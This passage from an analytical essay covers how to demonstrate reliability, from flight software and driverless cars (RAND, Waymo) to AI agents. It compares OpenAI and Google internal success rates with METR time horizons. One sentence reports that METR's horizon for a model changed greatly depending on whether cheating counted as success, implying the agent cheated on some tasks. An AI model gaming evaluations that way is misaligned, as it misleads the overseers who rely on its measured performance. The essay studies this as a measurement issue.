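|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure isn't enough to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often. To tell them apart with small chances of error, the tester has to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

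The billing company's target is far easier. One failure in 1,000 half-hour runs is one per 500 hours of machine time, and Butler and Finelli classify anything worse than one per 1,000 hours as low reliability. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out showing 99.9% reliability for an agent, which takes about 62 days of machine time.

Testing time also depends on how often the system is used. A flight controller processes at least ten inputs a second and could fail on any of them. If it received one input a day and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, verifying the same requirement would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. A nightly job also runs only once a day, but each test run takes half an hour.

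Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

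The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that one team's program gets wrong is probably hard for the others too. MAKER's voting copies of a language model had the same weakness. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system, so voting may make the software more reliable without making its reliability easier to prove.

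### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a period without failures reveals about a longer period to come. They used Bayesian reasoning, starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test result.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour. Suppose that before the test every value of λ seems equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ gets through a test of t0 hours without failing with probability exp(-λ·t0), so a clean test makes high values of λ much less plausible and low values only slightly less. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the updated belief about λ is

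t0·exp(-λ·t0)

The chance of surviving another t hours is exp(-λ·t) for any given λ. Averaging this over the updated belief gives

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t0/(t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of 10,000 more is 9%, and of a million more, 0.1%. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

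If we count runs instead of hours, the chance that the next m runs all succeed after n clean runs is (n+1)/(n+m+1). If the billing company completes its 2,995 runs without a failure, it has an 89% chance of getting through the next year without one, and about a 50% chance of getting through the next eight.

Someone who already had good reason to trust the system would reach a higher figure, but most of that confidence would come from what they believed before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test must have put it at about 46% before.

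They considered whether a developer's past successes could justify such a strong initial belief. If all ten products made with a method were reliable enough, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough too. That probability is far too low to support a claim about failures per billion hours, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

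Regulators found ways to avoid requiring proof of very low software failure rates. Guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical failure rate and instead called for developers to follow and document good practice. British nuclear guidelines barred engineers from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so engineers had to add separate safety systems. Littlewood and Strigini favour designs like these, which don't require near-perfect software. An independent check of the billing company's totals every morning would serve the same purpose.

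### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

ln(0.05)/ln(1 - 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

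Showing that the cars are *safer* than human drivers takes longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. A 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes during the test. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and has since fallen.

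Testing the injury rate takes much less driving than testing the death rate because injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The zero-failure test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles, or two months for the hundred cars. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes 161 million miles.

### Waymo's driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

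| Type of crash | Waymo | People, over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

With this many events, chance can't explain the difference in injury crashes. But Waymo adjusts the human figure, raising it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police and weighting it by where its cars drive. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

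Independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries and don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the RAND standard. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

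The rarer an event is, the more miles it takes to test its rate. The test from the second section that allows one failure requires a distance over which human drivers would average 4.74 events. That distance is 1.3 million miles for injury crashes at Waymo's human benchmark and 435 million miles for deaths at RAND's rate. If Waymo's cars reduced both rates by 82%, they would have about a 79% chance of passing either test. The 435 million miles is far less than the 11 billion needed to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths, because an 82% reduction is so much larger.

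### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a bug fix weakens the earlier evidence, because it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. Confidence that the fix hasn't introduced such a fault comes mainly from running the new version for a long time.

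Suppose the billing company's agent has passed its 2,995 runs when the supplier updates the model. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the update has added a fault that ruins one night in 100. The company would need 239 more clean runs to reduce that probability to 1%. If the suspected fault ruins only one night in 1,000, it would need 2,397, about 80% as many as in the original test.

Waymo's 271 million miles likewise come from a series of software versions. The company reviews each release before deploying it and uses the crash data as a check afterwards. It reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, at 220 million in its June update (Waymo, 2026), and at 271 million. This agreement is weak evidence of steady performance because each total includes all the earlier miles. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, the overall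 reduction would have dropped only to about 79%.

Looking at those miles separately would reveal the problem. They should contain about 34 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, and about 67 if the rate doubled. Three months of driving is therefore enough to detect a large increase in injury crashes after an update, but not in the most serious crashes, since Waymo has had only about one per 90 million miles.

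### Applying these methods to language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapted this kind of reasoning to AI. Their method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as software engineers do, as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. The mix of tasks must match what users actually set, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9% of simple tasks and 95% of hard ones. Its reliability per task is 99.4% for a user with one hard task in ten, but only 97.5% for a user with an even mix.

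The method is *hierarchical* because it groups tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and divides these into subdomains. It treats domains as independent but uses results in one subdomain to inform estimates for neighbouring ones, so success at Python is some evidence about C++. It is *imprecise* because the tester supplies a range of reasonable initial beliefs instead of just one, so the method gives a range of answers.

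Such estimates fall as the required number of tasks without a failure grows. In a simplified example with one kind of task, a model has completed 300 test tasks without a failure. Before the test, a cautious tester considers every success rate equally likely. A confident tester starts with the belief they would hold if the model had already completed 1,000 other tasks without a failure.

| Future tasks that must all succeed | Cautious tester | Confident tester |
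|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 75% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 57% |

The testers almost agree about the next task, but their estimates for the next thousand differ by 34 percentage points. Reporting a range shows this disagreement, which a benchmark score of 100% would hide. But the range can't show which tester is right, and 300 tasks are too few to make their estimates converge.

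HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and that the model starts each one with no memory of the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents' work violates this assumption when outcomes depend on one another through memory or tools, and that such work needs a fundamentally different reliability model. The restriction may matter less if a tester counts a whole run as one task. The steps within a billing run depend on each other, but separate test runs can start from identical copies of the accounts. In actual use, successive runs work on the same accounts, so a wrong balance on Monday is still there on Tuesday.

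### Using ordinary work as a test

Waymo obtained its evidence by carrying passengers. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in early 2026, its fleet covers RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for the hypothetical hundred test cars. Agents can also accumulate runs by doing real work. If a thousand companies each used an agent for one nightly job, they would produce 3,000 runs in three nights, and they would be paying for the work anyway. But failures in use have real consequences, so the first users need to check the results or start with jobs where mistakes do little harm.

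Agents' failures are harder to count than car crashes. To count crashes, IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge 736 crashes individually. They found that only 22% were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them. But they could ignore the millions of miles on which nothing happened. A billing agent that enters a wrong total may leave no sign of the error, so someone also has to check the nightly runs that seem successful.

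Developers also replace their models every few months. If each version lasts four months, one company's nightly job runs about 120 times per version. Even if every run succeeds, that supports a success rate of only 97.5%. Pooling runs from many companies would give a larger sample, but their jobs differ far more than miles of city driving do.

Driving risk varies too. The injury-crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo can correct for this because public records show where people drive and crash. Office work has no comparable record of how often people attempt each kind of task and fail. A pooled success rate of 99.9% could therefore include a company whose agent fails every night because its accounts have some feature that other companies' accounts lack.

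## Success rates on staff work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have begun publishing how often their agents succeed at work assigned by their own staff. These runs cost nothing extra, because the staff wanted the work done anyway. The results look far worse than METR's. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on this internal work is about ten minutes, compared with more than six hours in an estimate based on METR's data.

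### What OpenAI counts as a success

In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for, and sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

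In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) gave newer figures from an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August 1 and October 18, agents completed 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

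These percentages exclude tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so the remainder is not the failure rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, misreads the 25% as meaning that agents fail 75% of such coding tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of those tasks with or without help, more than twice the unaided figure.

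The same September post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes the words "under human direction", so a system could meet it even with a low success rate when working unaided.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He puts the horizons in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, at 111 and 114 times those figures.

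Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's measure, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's October percentages allow a rough check of Naam's 12 minutes. On a logistic curve through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), the log-odds of success fall by 0.46 each time task length doubles. The curve crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the 80% result is close to Naam's.

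Google's figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on October 13. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, but it finds that AI is automating some components of that work while humans remain involved.

To estimate METR horizons, Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points, and a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 21 points. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 is 3.2 points wide, from 145.3 to 148.5. Ordinary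 error in the index would therefore change a horizon by perhaps 30%, far too little to explain the gap.

The conversion is less reliable on METR's side. With the common slope of 0.58 from METR's March note, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 140 hours, but METR trusts measurements with the 1.1 suite only up to 16 hours.

The ratio of 33 is more defensible than 133 because it compares OpenAI's results with the estimated horizon of the corresponding model rather than the best model from any company. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for both ratios, the corresponding model has an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a 50% horizon of about 35 hours. The 50% horizon roughly agrees with the working week that Faisal reported from METR's November update.

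In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from critics: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks staff set may be impossible. An Anthropic lead could inflate the 133, but it can't affect a comparison that matches models. The objection about impossible tasks is more serious.

### Growth since March

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. At METR's pace, it would have slightly more than doubled.

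OpenAI's percentages for March and October allow a similar comparison over seven months. With a separate curve fitted to each month, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This supports Naam, but the change in the 80% horizon is too small to trust. Given the rounding in the published percentages alone, that horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes for March and from 12 to 21 for October.

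Using a common slope of 0.58 for both months gives much faster growth. The log-odds of success rose by an average of 1.17 across the two ranges, which means the time horizon doubled twice in seven months, or once every 3.5 months. This is almost exactly the pace METR reported in November, so the growth in unaided success on tasks of two to eight hours is consistent with METR's trend. Naam's slow growth must come from shorter tasks, such as those near the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, or from extrapolating the curve to them.

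### Where a factor of 33 could come from

Part of the gap may come from how each organisation measures human time. METR's times are close to those of a skilled newcomer, and Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a task that OpenAI puts at 12 minutes would take between 1 and 3.5 hours by METR's measure. That difference alone would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. However, the comparison of newcomers and staff covers only a few issues, and OpenAI's classifier may be estimating a newcomer's time.

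Agents can also fail because they lack context. A researcher knows which results a colleague distrusts and which part of the code is about to change, but may not think to include this in the request. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with the necessary instructions.

Some staff work is also harder to specify or check. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score the results. Training may add to the difference. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has improved models' coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

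OpenAI's figures show that success rates vary widely with the type of work. The difference between 79% and 25% is 2.4 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.58 per doubling of task length, a task would have to become 18 times as long to lower an agent's success rate that much. Some of the difference may come from length, if serving code takes people longer to write than training runs take to check. Still, an average over all staff work depends heavily on how much of each type the staff delegate.

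Judging rules can have effects of the same size. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's 50% horizon for that model was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. OpenAI's decision to report unaided success is another such rule, and it is strict because people interrupt agents not only when they are stuck, but also when they themselves have changed their minds or want the result sooner. If interventions never spoil a run, the rate at which agents would have succeeded alone lies between the unaided rate and the total rate. For four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the rate of success alone could be anywhere from 35% to 70% or more, and the horizon would be almost six times as long at 70% as at 35%.

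Impossible tasks have a particularly large effect on an 80% horizon. If 19% of tasks were bound to fail whatever their length, an agent's 80% horizon would drop from the 6.6 hours that Naam's conversion implies to 11 minutes. If 20% were, it would have no 80% horizon. But impossible tasks can't fully explain OpenAI's results. With 19% of tasks impossible, the same agent would still succeed on 72% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 66% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI recorded 46% and 35%.

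Including interventions in the calculation accounts for the remaining gap. In this invented example, 15% of requests are impossible. The fourth column shows the share of successes that would have to be unaided to match the internal figures.

| Human time | Success predicted from METR's data | After removing impossible requests | Share of successes without intervention | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
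| 12 minutes | 99% | 84% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 89% | 76% | 61% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 82% | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The 50% in the bottom row is the highest figure consistent with OpenAI's September report, since over half of successes at that length involved an intervention. OpenAI's internal results are therefore consistent with an agent as capable as METR's data suggest, but also with one that makes more mistakes on real work than on METR's tasks.

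Researchers may also be giving agents harder work as they come to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, which corrects for longer tasks but not for harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the comparison between March and October.

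An agent's recorded success rate can fall even as the agent improves, if its users start delegating harder tasks. Suppose an agent improves from 90% to 95% on easy four-hour tasks and from 30% to 50% on hard ones, while easy tasks fall from 80% to 40% of the four-hour tasks its users delegate. Its recorded success rate drops from 78% to 68%.

The published figures are enough to distinguish types of work and to rule out a fixed share of impossible requests as the sole cause of the gap, but not to separate lower reliability from missing context, harder requests and unnecessary interventions. To do that, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks several times without help and check whether agents failed tasks they had completed before. Several of the other causes could each account for much of the 33-fold gap, so it is weak evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. It is much better evidence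 that a METR horizon is a poor guide to how long a task someone can hand over without supervising it.

### Usage records as a cheap test

OpenAI certainly has enough agent runs to measure success rates. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. By October, according to EconoTimes, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. At the median rate, one researcher's agents would use $60,000 of computing in 25 days, which equals the model fees for the billing company's 2,995-run test. Emberson describes how quickly this spending has been growing in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

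But in that test, having people grade every run cost $112,000, more than the model fees, and using ordinary work as the test doesn't reduce that expense. OpenAI avoids it by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes. The classifier may be accurate enough to distinguish 23% from 46%, but to measure a success rate of 99.9%, it would have to make fewer than one mistake in a thousand.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes causes a similar problem. If agents succeed on 99.9% of the tasks with a clear outcome, but 1% of all tasks have an uncertain outcome, the true success rate could be as low as 98.9%. The uncertain tasks may well have a higher failure rate than the rest, because people tend to abandon work that is going badly.

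Retries can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success and the user retries once after a failure, 99% of tasks will end in success. Counting finished tasks instead of attempts would therefore give a success rate of 99% instead of 90%. Unrecorded human corrections also inflate the success rate, which is why Waymo's safety evidence comes from miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

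A company could remove much of this bias by choosing a random sample of tasks before the agent starts. Staff would not step in on those tasks until the agent submitted its work, and a reviewer would then check every result, including the apparent successes. If the agent completed 299 such tasks without a failure, the company could claim a 99% success rate on the mix of work it currently delegates. Checking them would cost about $11,000, as in the billing example, plus whatever the staff lost by not stepping in when they saw an agent going wrong.

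To show a 99.9% success rate, a company would need a sample ten times as large, and few companies have 2,995 tasks that they can let agents do without help. Usage records are more useful for choosing what to test. If agents almost never need help with one recurring job, the company can use its testing budget to run that job repeatedly without help.
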